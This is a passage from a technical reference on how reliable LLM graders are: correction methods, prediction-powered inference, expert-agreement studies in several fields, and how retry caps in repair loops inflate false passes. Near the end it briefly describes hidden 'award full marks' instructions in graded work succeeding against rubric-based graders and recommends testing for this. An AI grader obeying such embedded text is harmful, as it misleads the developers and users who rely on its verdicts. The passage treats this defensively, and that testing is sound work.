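Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a case where an AI grader ranked two models in the wrong order. The models answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma 3 12B scored 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of the grader, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same grader error rates made the result worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind.

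The grader could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but it did noticeably better on Qwen's. The correction divides by Youden's *J*, the difference between the grader's pass rates on good and bad work, which is 0.70 in the valuation example. When *J* is close to zero, the division magnifies even a small error. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring *J* separately for each writer before using shared error rates.

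### Combining a few human verdicts with many grader verdicts

If the firm can label some criteria from every new batch, it can use *prediction-powered inference* instead of assuming that old error rates still hold. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. The grader judges everything, people judge a small random sample, and the sample shows how far off the grader is.

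Suppose a new batch has 5,000 criteria, people judge a random 200 of them, and the results match the earlier table. People pass 80% of the sample and the grader passes 81%, so the grader's pass rate is one percentage point too high. If the grader passes 79% of the other 4,800 criteria, the simplest estimate for the batch is 79 − 1 = 78%.

The same calculation can start from the human verdicts:

> estimate = people's pass rate on the sample + λ × (grader's pass rate on the rest − grader's pass rate on the sample)

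The grader passes more of the sample than of the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to have slightly better work. The weight λ (lambda) controls how much the estimate moves in response. With λ = 1 the estimate is 78%, and with λ = 0 it stays at the human graders' 80%. Here, a weight of about 0.7 gives the most precise estimate, 78.6%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives an equivalent formula and notes that, for any fixed weight, the estimate is unbiased even if the grader is biased. If the grader is useless, the best weight is close to zero and the firm has to rely on the human grades from the sample.

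How much the grader helps depends on its correlation with people, *r*:

> value of each human verdict = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*² × share of the batch without human verdicts)

In the example, *r*² is about 0.51 and 96% of the batch has no human verdict, so combining the grader's verdicts with the 200 human ones is as informative as having about 390 human verdicts alone, a gain of about 1.96 times. The margin of error falls from about 5.5 points to 4. Adding more grader verdicts would help little, because even an unlimited number would only raise the gain to slightly more than 2 times. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that the method is worthwhile when *r*² is at least 0.4, and that a grader with an *r*² below 0.2 is too poor to use.

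Correcting for known error rates saves less labelling if the firm only wants one estimate. In this example, the corrected estimate would be about as precise as one based on the 200 human verdicts alone. Lee and colleagues tried seven graders on votes from Chatbot Arena, and using the human labels directly was more precise for all seven. Known error rates are more useful when the firm can apply them to many batches without paying for new labels.

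Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample from the batch it describes. If the firm applied the one-point adjustment from its old sample to the batch where the grader passed 67%, it would get 66%. The answer at the old error rates is 60%, because the share of unmet criteria has doubled and the grader therefore gives more false passes. Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction for this reason. But Fiedler's biology example shows the value of fresh labels. With human labels for each model, a version of prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, though by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

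A firm that can label part of each batch should use prediction-powered inference. If it has only old labels, it can use the error-rate correction, as long as the writer and the type of work haven't changed much.

### Why a ranking can be right when many verdicts are wrong

Suppose one writer meets 80% of criteria and another meets 70%. With the error rates above, the grader passes 81% of the first writer's criteria and 74% of the second's. Its mistakes shrink the gap from 10 points to 7 but don't change the order. Collot and colleagues derive the general rule:

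> difference the grader reports = *J* × true difference

If *J* is positive and the same for both writers, enough verdicts will put them in the right order.

*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of choices between two chatbots' answers. Suppose people prefer one chatbot 60% of the time, there are no ties, and GPT-5.2 is equally reliable whichever answer people prefer. It would then choose that chatbot's answer about 54% of the time. Over thousands of comparisons, that is enough to show which chatbot is ahead, but GPT-5.2's single verdicts are too unreliable to settle a dispute over one answer.

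Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash score three AI research systems on 931 criteria. The two graders agreed on 78.5% of individual verdicts, with a kappa of only 0.53, but they ranked the systems in the same order. This is weak evidence that AI graders rank systems reliably, because there are only six ways to order three systems and only one grader found a statistically clear gap between the top two. The study also compares two AI graders with each other, and both could be wrong.

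A grader that agrees closely with people can still lead to false conclusions when comparing systems. Arawjo simulated studies in which two systems were equally good and counted how often standard tests on the grader's raw scores found a difference. With 1-to-5 scores, false findings were most frequent when common measures of agreement with people were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range many researchers would call excellent. This is probably because a small bias towards one system is easier to detect when there is little random noise. With yes-or-no verdicts, false findings were less frequent at higher kappa but still occurred.

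Anyone who publishes a comparison based on a grader should therefore say whether the scores are raw or corrected. Fiedler also asks for the number of human labels, the grader's error rates for each writer, and intervals that include the uncertainty in those rates. If the error rates clearly differ between writers, it makes sense to make a weaker claim.

### How well people agree

A kappa of 0.71 is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on the same criteria. This is the *human ceiling*. Suppose the two analysts agreed on 184 of the 200 criteria before they discussed anything. Each had passed 160, so chance agreement is 68% and their kappa is 0.75. (RuVerBench's labellers, working with cleaner criteria, reached 0.81.)

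The grader's 0.71 measures its agreement with the settled verdicts, while the analysts' 0.75 measures agreement between two people's first attempts, so the close scores don't show that the grader is almost as good as an analyst. If each analyst was right on half of the 16 disputed criteria, each would match the settled verdicts on 96% of criteria, a kappa of 0.88. Each would have wrongly passed 4 of the 40 unmet criteria, while the grader wrongly passed 10.

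As with RuVerBench's labellers, this comparison slightly favours the human analysts because they helped decide the settled verdicts. Using a third analyst who took no part in the discussion would be fairer.

Analysts can disagree for several reasons, and discussion can't resolve every disagreement. If one analyst overlooked a cell, the other can point to it. If they read the criterion differently, the firm should rewrite it and have people judge the output again. But two competent analysts can also read the criterion the same way, look at the same evidence and still disagree. If they are forced to agree on one verdict, the grader will be marked wrong for giving the other, even though that verdict was also reasonable.

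In that case, the person responsible for the valuations can choose a policy and add it to the rubric, like the earlier test for growth rates. If no policy makes sense, the firm can accept either verdict and leave the criterion out of the error rates, as long as it reports how many criteria it left out. A large number means the rubric doesn't define good work clearly enough for a loop to enforce it.

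A majority vote can hide a consistent difference between groups. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) simulated two groups of people with different standards. An AI that followed the larger group usually passed the paper's test for whether an AI can replace a human, even though it ignored the smaller group's standards. If lenders and investors would judge a valuation differently and both will rely on it, the firm should test the grader against each group separately.

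### Can the grader replace a person?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test designed to give a yes-or-no answer on whether an AI grader is good enough to replace a person. Accuracy and kappa have no natural cut-off for deciding this. The *alternative annotator test* checks whether the AI represents a group of people about as well as a member of that group does. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items.

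With three analysts, it works like this:

1. Leave out one analyst.
2. On each criterion, check whether the grader or the absent analyst agrees better with the other two. A tie counts for both.
3. Work out how often the grader does at least as well as the analyst, and how often the analyst does at least as well as the grader.
4. Test whether the grader's share is high enough, after allowing it a margin because it is cheaper.
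5. Repeat for the other analysts, and adjust for having run several tests.

The grader passes if it succeeds against at least half of the analysts. Calderon and colleagues tested six models, all old now, on ten sets of human judgements. On nine of the sets, at least one model passed with at least one prompt.

Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 when the people are experts, because experts cost more, but a useless grader can pass with that margin when most criteria are met. Suppose three experts agree perfectly on 100 criteria, 90 of which are met, and the grader marks every one as met. The grader does as well as each expert on 90% of the criteria, while each expert does at least as well as the grader on all of them. The gap is 0.1, which is within the margin, so the grader passes the test. Calderon and colleagues describe a version for unbalanced samples, and anyone testing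 a repair loop should use it or include many more failures in the sample.

The newer test by Omar and colleagues, who include all three people who wrote the original, handles this case correctly. It takes three human verdicts on each item, replaces one with the AI's, and measures how much the agreement changes, after correcting for chance. By default, the AI may increase disagreement by no more than 10%. When experts agree perfectly, the AI may not add any disagreement, so a grader that passes everything fails the test. The new test also works when different people judged different items, which the old one doesn't allow.

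Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 sets of judgements about text, images, audio and video. With a standard step-by-step reasoning prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and judgement set. Counting the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination raised this to 95, but that figure is probably too generous because the prompt was chosen after seeing the results. One set of image labels had known correct answers, so the researchers could check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

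About 100 items were often enough for a model to pass the test, but that is far too few to measure a false-pass rate well if only 20 of the criteria are unmet. Passing also means little when people barely agree. In simulations, an AI that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only at 0.2 or above. In either version, the grader only has to match the people who take part, so a pass against three interns doesn't justify replacing a senior analyst's approval with the grader.

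## How closely graders match experts in medicine, law, code and schools

Researchers have compared AI graders with real physicians, lawyers, engineers and examiners, unlike the invented analysts in the valuation example. Studies in each field tend to use a different measure, so the results don't form a single ranking.

### Medicine

Medical studies mostly report *macro F1*, the average of two scores, one for met criteria and one for unmet ones. Each score is:

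> F1 = 2 × correct verdicts of that kind ÷ (2 × correct verdicts of that kind + false passes + false fails)

The valuation grader, whose kappa was 0.71, would have a macro F1 of 0.86. A grader that passed everything would score 0.44 on the same sample.

In 2025, HealthBench's developers compared their grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians on 34 standard criteria for a chatbot's behaviour. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. The physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the conversation's theme.

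The same paper attributes the 0.709 mainly to disagreement between physicians, which affected about 22.5% of cases and limits how well any grader can do. But that limit is higher than 0.709. Suppose two physicians judge each reply, and a grader matches them wherever they agree and sides with one of them where they don't. On average, it would disagree with each physician half as often as they disagree with each other, so its macro F1 would be about 0.79 to 0.87. GPT-4.1 matched a physician's judgments about as well as another physician would, but a better grader could score higher.

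*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, tested graders on 52 of the original English cases. The graders' macro F1 was about 0.67, compared with 0.73 between physicians. For the Japanese cases, two physicians judged the same 911 criteria and agreed on 75.6% of them, with a kappa of only 0.51.

As in the valuation example, how good a grader looks depends on what it is compared with. The physicians' macro F1 was 0.756 against each other, but 0.858 and 0.898 against the settled verdicts. *JHealthBench-L* scores graders against the settled verdicts but uses 0.756 as its reference line, so a grader could score above that line and still do worse than either physician.

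More recent models have not closed the gap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three low-priced models as graders on a sample from HealthBench in September 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna matched the physicians' majority verdict 70.4% of the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 76.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 79.6%. More expensive models may do better.

### Law

Lawyers disagree about written answers at least as much as physicians do. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had an intraclass correlation of 0.58 with the others'. In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 people marked each script on an 18-point scale, and the highest and lowest marks for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points.

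These are some of the results that Nagl collected for AI graders:

| Task | Human reference | Grader's agreement with it | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| US legal research, 341 yes-or-no verdicts | Majority of three attorneys | Kappa 0.71 to 0.73 | Kappa 0.64 |
| Chinese practice tasks | At least three experts | Correlation 0.72 to 0.86 | Correlation 0.84 to 0.88 |
| German case solutions | Average of three reviewers | Correlation 0.76 | Intraclass correlation 0.63 |
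| German public-law mock exam, 16 scripts | Instructor | Weighted kappa 0.91 | Weighted kappa 0.91 |
| Four US law-school exams, 205 scripts | Professor | Correlation 0.78 to 0.93 | Measured on one question only |

Nagl warns that the first row, where the graders seem to beat the attorneys, is not a like-for-like comparison. A simple model shows why. Suppose that half of the criteria are met and that each attorney independently has a 90% chance of judging each criterion correctly. Two attorneys would then have a kappa of 0.64 with each other, as in the table. But a fourth attorney would have a kappa of about 0.76 with the majority of the other three, because the majority is right more often than any one attorney. On these assumptions, the graders were slightly worse than one more attorney.

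As Nagl points out, a grader that gives every script three points too many still correlates perfectly with the examiner, but the error matters a great deal when the score determines whether a script passes.

Nagl concludes that task-specific rubrics improve graders' agreement with people more than anything else does. In one German study, the grader's weighted kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.60 on criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 on public law when it received both the marking scheme and a sample solution. But the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement. For GPT-5, the marking scheme helped more than the solution did. Lin's exam study seems to show the opposite, since the official answer mattered and the detailed criteria added almost nothing, but it measured whether graders agreed with each other. A grader can also learn from a marking scheme what the particular examiner rewards, which it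 can't work out from the correct answer.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEXRUBRIC*, tested single verdicts and rankings on the same material. Their benchmark has 649 Chinese legal questions and 12,337 yes-or-no criteria written by experts. Three legal experts applied the criteria to six models' answers to 50 of the questions, giving roughly 5,700 verdicts each. The AI grader, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with an expert on 79.4% of criteria on average, with a kappa of 0.59. The paper doesn't report how well the experts agreed with each other, so the modest agreement could reflect poor grading or criteria that lawyers themselves dispute.

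The rankings matched better. Chen, Li and colleagues use Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The grader's average tau with the experts was 0.80. Six models make 15 pairs, so the grader and an expert disagreed on the order of one or two pairs on average. Two of the six models were less than 0.1 points apart on the full benchmark, so swapping them would hardly count as a mistake.

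Three other graders ranked 18 models almost exactly as Qwen did, with taus of 0.97 to 0.99. This was a much easier test, because the models' scores ranged from 6% to 75% and most pairs of models were far apart. The result shows that changing the grader would barely change the leaderboard, but not that the graders apply the law correctly.

### Code

Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, present a benchmark of 284 programming tasks, in which coding agents answer questions about software, write tests or reorganise existing code. They checked its grading in three ways:

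| Comparison | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three graders with each other | 1,306 verdicts | Kappa 0.74 to 0.84 |
| One grader with itself over five runs | 510 criteria | Same verdict every time on 99.2% |
| Three graders with people | 200 verdicts | Kappa 0.78, 0.84 and 0.88 |

Although Claude Opus 4.5's 99.2% is the most impressive number, it is the least useful for judging correctness, because a grader can repeat the same mistake five times.

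The last row is good evidence that the graders are right. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with people most often, followed by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and Raghavendra and colleagues chose it to grade the whole benchmark. But the sample is too small to show whether Opus is a better grader than GPT-5. If met and unmet criteria were about equally common, Opus disagreed with people on 12 of the 200 verdicts and GPT-5 on 16. The answers in this sample also came from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so each model graded some of its own answers. Raghavendra and colleagues don't report how often two engineers would have agreed.

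The criteria may explain much of the good result, because experts had removed any that at least two of three reviewers considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. The grader's instructions also resolve common ambiguities. If a criterion lists examples after "such as", the work needs only one of them, and if it contains several checks, the work must meet them all. The graders mostly read a finished answer or a list of code changes, while RuVerBench's graders had to search much longer records.

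In code, too, a rubric can find faults that automatic tests miss. When agents reorganised code, the gap between the test pass rate and the share of attempts that met the essential criteria was roughly 15 to 40 percentage points, depending on the model. In many of the failures, the software still worked, but the agent had left old functions in place beside the new ones. A grader can see this in the list of changes, where deleted lines carry a minus sign.

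### School essays

Graders did much worse on essays by people learning English. Rao and Callison-Burch used a sample from ELLIPSE, a collection in which trained raters scored qualities such as grammar on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the shares of exact matches with the raters' average, rounded to a whole level:

| | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15.0% |
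| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.8% |
| One rater, compared with the other raters | 51.4% |

The models were too strict. People gave 36.3% of the scores at level 4 or 5, while none of the three models gave more than 4.2% at those levels. In a repair loop that required at least a 4, almost every essay would use all the allowed repairs, including many essays that a teacher would accept.

Rounding exaggerates the gap, because nearly half of the human averages fell exactly between two levels and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded them up. They also gave the models a reworded rubric and no sample essays, so the models may have lacked conventions that the raters knew. For example, the highest grammar level describes the writing as "native-like", and a literal reader might almost never give it to a learner. The researchers suggest rerunning the test with a grammar scale that lists observable features and with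 sample essays for each level; human-scored examples helped RULERS.

### Texas's state tests

Texas's scoring engine, the best-known case of automated scoring in schools, is a different kind of grader from the ones in this reference, though people often cite it as a failure of AI grading. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), it learns to imitate human scores separately for each question, using answers that people have already marked. It doesn't apply a new rubric the way a general-purpose language model does. State officials say it is not generative AI.

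Texas began using the engine in December 2023. Menchaca (2026) reports in the Texas Tribune article *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that schools asked for new scores on 2,758 reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. People did all the rescoring. In 2026, they raised more than 13,300 scores, or about a fifth of that year's requests.

Schools chose which tests to send, so that fifth is not the engine's error rate. According to a fuller reprint of the article, KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026), a school pays $50 if the score stays the same and nothing if it changes. Schools therefore have a reason to pick tests that look underscored. The state already rescored essays for free when a student was one point short of the next performance level, so one district sent in tests from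 students who were two points short. In Dallas, 34% of more than 5,100 submitted tests gained marks. In another district, rescoring changed scores on 29% of tests from grades 3 to 8 but only 8% of high-school English tests, according to KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026).

Texas also does not allow a rescore to lower a student's result, according to the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. Ordinary disagreement between two equally good and equally strict scorers would therefore produce thousands of increases and no decreases.

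Of the scores that were raised, people had originally given 42% and the engine 58%. The engine alone scored about 72% of answers in spring 2024, so if its share was similar in 2026, human scores were overrepresented among the corrections. This doesn't prove that the engine is more accurate, because the state sends people the unusual and borderline answers, which are harder to score.

State officials prefer to cite the share of all written answers on the reading tests that rescoring changed, which was less than 0.5%. Like the one-fifth figure, this is not an error rate, since nobody rescored most of the answers.

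In spring 2024, Texas sent a random sample of about 10% of answers to human scorers without showing them the engine's score, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. The engine met the state's performance standards on every question in that sample. It did badly on the answers where its confidence was lowest, which the state routes to people. The agency is assessing its own system, but the random sample makes this better evidence than the rescoring requests.

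### When two graders make the same mistake

A developer who distrusts a grader may ask a second one to confirm its verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch tested how useful this is, using graders built in very different ways. They compared two *decision models*, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with the three low-priced language models on 5,003 human-labelled verdicts from seven benchmarks. A decision model reads the work and the rubric and returns a probability for each permitted answer, without writing an explanation.

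Jev, a decision model, judged everything for about six cents, while the language models cost 29 to 325 times as much. In 27 accuracy comparisons with language models, Jev was clearly better in four and clearly worse in four, with no clear difference in the rest.

But the two kinds of grader often made the same mistakes. On the 84 graded-scale verdicts that Jev got wrong with the most confidence, the three language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 cases, or 96%. If the models' errors were unrelated, the expected figure would be about 50%. It is that high because each model often gives the same wrong level to other work with the same criterion and human score. For the Decider, the figure was 86.5%, against an expected 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 95% of Jev's confident errors and 80% of the Decider's.

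Some of these shared errors may not be errors. Jev made 72 confident mistakes on work that several people rated, and the raters disagreed among themselves in 62 of those cases. They all agreed in the other 10.

In the sample of 200 valuation criteria, the grader passed 162, 10 of them wrongly, so 6.2% of its passes were wrong. If a second grader with the same error rates checks those 162 and its mistakes are independent, it passes only two or three of the 10 faults, and 1.7% of the double passes are wrong. If it instead repeats 96% of the first grader's false passes, the share stays at 6.2%, and the developer has paid for a second grader and sent about eight sound criteria back for repair with no benefit. The 96% comes from the most confident errors, so ordinary false passes would probably repeat less often, but assuming independent mistakes is too optimistic.

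Combining the graders in other ways did little to improve accuracy. The researchers simulated an arrangement in which the decision model answers when it is confident and passes everything else to a language model. This often cut costs, but even with the ideal confidence threshold, it was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single low-priced grader. Panels of several graders did no better.

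The leading models on RuVerBench mostly made different mistakes, probably because its criteria were less subjective. Mistakes on such criteria are more often slips, which vary from model to model. But when a rubric leaves out something that human raters take for granted, every AI grader lacks the same information, so the second check should use a new source, such as an official answer, a program that recalculates the figures, or a person who knows the field.

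### Which criteria graders get right

Graders match experts most closely when they check whether something specific is present and can see the evidence. Most of the code criteria were of this kind, as were the attorneys' yes-or-no criteria for legal research. Graders do worst when they have to judge how good something is on a scale that takes experience to apply, as with the essays. This comparison is rough because the studies differ in models, samples and measures.

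Yes-or-no wording doesn't settle the matter by itself. HealthBench's criteria are also yes-or-no questions, but physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets them.

AI graders are also weak at judging valid but unusual answers. In a study of the Thai bar exam, three examiners read an unclear grading rule in two defensible ways. Of 26 AI graders, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's. In the study of German case solutions, the grader's scores differed most from people's on presentation and on results reached by a different route from the sample solution. Nagl found no study that deliberately tested a legal grader with alternative solutions. In a repair loop, a grader with this weakness could push a writer with a sound but unexpected approach back towards the standard one, so the rubric should state when several approaches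 are acceptable.

Graders can also miss a single error serious enough to fail the whole answer. In a Polish study, an AI grader with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis scored three AI-written judgments from an exam for a public-procurement appeals board. It gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, but the examiners had failed all three for fundamental errors, with 8 to 37 points. Making each known fatal error a separate, mandatory criterion might prevent this, though nobody tested that on the Polish judgments.

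Sometimes the rubric is at fault, and human graders fail with it too. In JudgmentBench, practising attorneys graded answers that a model had written at three levels of quality. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order when they compared answers in pairs, but 0.15 when they used the rubric. GPT-5.4's correlations were 0.38 in pairs and 0.20 with the rubric. The quality levels were artificial, and nobody had validated the rubrics on graded answers, so the gap might be smaller on real work. A developer can check for this problem by having an expert rank a few finished artifacts without the rubric and seeing whether the rubric scores give the same order.

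Finally, an expert would ignore a sentence in the work that told them to award full marks, but an AI grader may obey it. Nagl cites research in which such hidden instructions succeeded in 56.9% of attacks on average across rubric-based graders. The writer may include one unintentionally by copying it from a web page along with other text. A developer can test for this problem by adding such an instruction to work that should fail and checking that the grader still fails it.

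## How the cap changes what gets accepted

The error rates in the last two sections are for a single grading. A repair loop may grade several versions of the same work, and it stops at the first pass without rechecking it. Each version that is still bad therefore gives the grader another chance to pass it by mistake.

### From one grading to several

Suppose that each attempt by the writer is good with probability *q*. The grader accepts a good artifact with probability *a* and a bad one with probability *b*. These are rates for the whole artifact, and a developer can estimate *a* and *b* by comparing the grader's decisions with human ones. The grader accepts an attempt either because it is good or by mistake, so:

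> *s* = chance of acceptance at one grading = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

If the attempts are independent, the grader rejects all *k* of them with probability (1 − *s*)ᵏ. This gives the two results that matter:

> chance of acceptance within *k* gradings = 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

> share of accepted work that is good = *qa* ÷ *s*

The second formula doesn't contain *k*, so for one task with fixed rates, work that passes at the tenth grading is exactly as likely to be good as work that passes at the first. A higher cap only increases the chance that the work passes.

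The danger is clearest when the writer can't do the task at all, for instance because the valuation needs figures that the company has never published. Then *q* is 0 and every pass is a false pass. With *b* at 10%:

| Cap on gradings | Chance of a false pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

When a hard job keeps failing and a user raises Anthropic's cap from the default of 3 to the maximum of 20, the user will see more passes even if the work never improves.

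Exam retakes cause the same problem. *Retake Opportunities, Pass Probabilities, and Preparation for Exams* (Bertola, 2024) uses the same formula for the chance of passing within a given number of attempts, and points out that only students who fail retake the exam. Later bad luck therefore never cancels out good luck on an early attempt, so allowing many retakes makes a pass a weaker sign of competence.

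### Easy and hard tasks together

Most batches of work contain tasks of different difficulty, and this changes the result. Suppose half the tasks are easy for the writer (*q* = 0.8) and half are hard (*q* = 0.05), while *a* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.10 for both. Here is what happens to 1,000 tasks, with rounded figures:

| Grading | Good work accepted | Bad work accepted | Share of these passes that are good | Good so far | Bad so far |
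|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 404 | 58 | 88% | 404 | 58 |
| 2 | 104 | 43 | 71% | 508 | 100 |
| 3 | 36 | 35 | 50% | 544 | 136 |
| 4 | 19 | 30 | 39% | 563 | 166 |
| 5 | 14 | 26 | 35% | 576 | 192 |

The share of good passes falls from one row to the next because hard tasks make up more of what is left, not because the writer or the grader gets worse. At every grading, 97% of accepted work is good on easy tasks, compared with a third on hard tasks. The first grading accepts 390 of the 500 easy tasks but only about 71 of the hard ones, so hard tasks make up 80% of what is left. After the second grading they make up 94%, and the share of good passes then approaches the one-third for hard tasks.

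Moving from one grading to three raises good deliveries from 40% to 54% of all tasks and bad ones from 6% to 14%. Three gradings are still far better than releasing every first draft, which would deliver 42.5% good work and 57.5% bad. With a cap of 20, the loop would deliver 65% good work and 33% bad, and about 2% of tasks would end without a pass.

How many gradings a piece of work took to pass is therefore evidence of its quality. In this batch, a pass at the first grading is wrong about one time in eight, and a pass at the fifth is wrong nearly two times in three. Anthropic's event log numbers the gradings from 0, so a developer can store that number with the verdict. The strength of this evidence depends on the mix of tasks. If every task were equally hard and the error rates were fixed, the number of gradings would not be evidence of quality.

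Difficulty varies a great deal in practice. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), one small Llama model solved problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have produced at least one correct answer to 96% of them. The measured rates for each problem give only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. That model is old, but *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also reports that GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply between steps in chains of arithmetic.

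The share of good passes also falls in real code. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. They accepted the first program that passed the benchmark's own tests, then checked it with a much more thorough set of tests. Programs accepted after more attempts were more often wrong, because by then the models had already solved the easy problems.

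Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B resemble the invented ones above. About 58% of the problems were easy, with an average success rate of 87%, compared with 13% for the rest. The basic tests accepted a quarter of bad programs and, in the researchers' model, all good ones. With these numbers, the formulas give a good share of 84% at the first attempt, 58% at the second and 42% at the third.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked when further attempts stop being worthwhile. When they assumed that a bad program does four times as much harm as a good one does good, the best cap was 5 or lower for all four models in that comparison, even with no penalty for extra attempts. When the assumed harm was high enough, it was best not to try at all. The decline was much steeper for some models than for others, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Their checker was a set of tests, so the result supports the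 arithmetic but is weak evidence of how quickly an AI grader's passes get worse.

### Requiring every criterion to pass

The examples above set *a* at 95% for the whole artifact, which is hard to achieve with a long rubric because each criterion is another chance for a false fail. If its mistakes were independent, the valuation grader, which wrongly failed 5% of met criteria, would accept a flawless twelve-criterion workbook only 0.95¹² = 54% of the time. To reach 95%, it would have to be right on 99.6% of met criteria.

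The same rule also keeps bad work out. This grader wrongly passed 25% of unmet criteria, so a workbook with one fault gets through only if the grader misses that fault and passes the other eleven criteria:

> 0.25 × 0.95¹¹ ≈ 14%

Here are the chances for workbooks with different numbers of faults:

| Unmet criteria out of 12 | Chance of acceptance at one grading |
|---|---|
| 0 | 54% |
| 1 | 14% |
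| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 1% |

Some of this protection is accidental, because the grader can miss a workbook's real fault but still stop it by wrongly failing a criterion that the workbook meets. A grader that never wrongly failed anything would accept 25% of the workbooks with one fault. The table also shows that a single value of *b* is too simple, because *b* rises as the writer fixes faults. Work that is nearly right is therefore the most likely to pass wrongly.

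In this example, 46% of flawless workbooks go back for a needless repair. If each new verdict is independent and the repairs leave the work sound, 90% of them will pass within three gradings. That is probably too optimistic, because a grader that misreads a criterion may misread it again, and then a flawless workbook can use up all its allowed repairs. Needless repairs can also do damage. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), telling a model to revise without naming any fault broke 69 of 265 correct solutions to school mathematics problems.

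With a cap of 1, a false fail can't be corrected. Iyengar examined a coding agent that fixed 32.5% of a set of real software problems in one attempt. When an AI grader had to approve each fix before release, the share fell to 25.1% because the grader rejected some correct fixes. Iyengar counts a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad, but someone who would be harmed by a wrong fix might still prefer to have the grader.

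### What the published analyses agree on

Several teams have published the same formulas, mostly for systems that make a fresh attempt each time. Iyengar multiplies the two results above to get the chance of delivering good work:

> chance of a good delivery within *k* gradings = (*qa* ÷ *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ)

As *k* grows, this approaches *qa* ÷ *s* but never exceeds it. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also gives *qa* ÷ *s* as the share of good work among passes, and shows that a loop without a cap needs 1 ÷ *s* attempts on average. In the mixed batch, that is 1.3 attempts for an easy task and 7 for a hard one. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop with a cap and also finds that extra retries make the loop less likely to run out of attempts but don't make accepted work more reliable.

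Because of this limit, a weaker writer with a grader can do worse than a stronger writer without one. On the hard tasks above, a third of accepted work is good, so a stronger writer whose first drafts are good 40% of the time would do better with no grader. Stroebl and colleagues found this on the Python exercises, where some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o no matter how many attempts they had.

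To make passes more reliable, a developer has to improve the writer or find a grader that better distinguishes good work from bad. Zhao and colleagues calculate that when several checks must all accept the same attempt, and their mistakes are independent, each extra check multiplies the odds that accepted work is bad by *b* ÷ *a*. On the hard tasks, a second check would raise the share of accepted work that is good from 33% to 83%, but the loop would need about 18 attempts on average to get a pass, up from 7.

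In the mixed batch with a cap of 3, the second check would cut bad deliveries from 14% of tasks to 1.5% and leave good deliveries at about 55%. No change to the cap comes close to that result. But the improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes, and Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight AI graders.

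A developer can also set a stricter standard for passing. Dorner and colleagues prove that developers generally can't predict how well a strict standard will work from results with a lenient one. Two graders can look equally good when they reject little and then differ widely when they reject a lot, so a developer has to test the grader at the strictness the loop will use.

Liu and colleagues show that small error rates add up when each step of a job builds on the last accepted one. If a job has ten steps, each as easy as the easy tasks above, and 97.4% of accepted steps are good, all ten will be good only 77% of the time, even with unlimited repairs.

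### Where the assumptions fail

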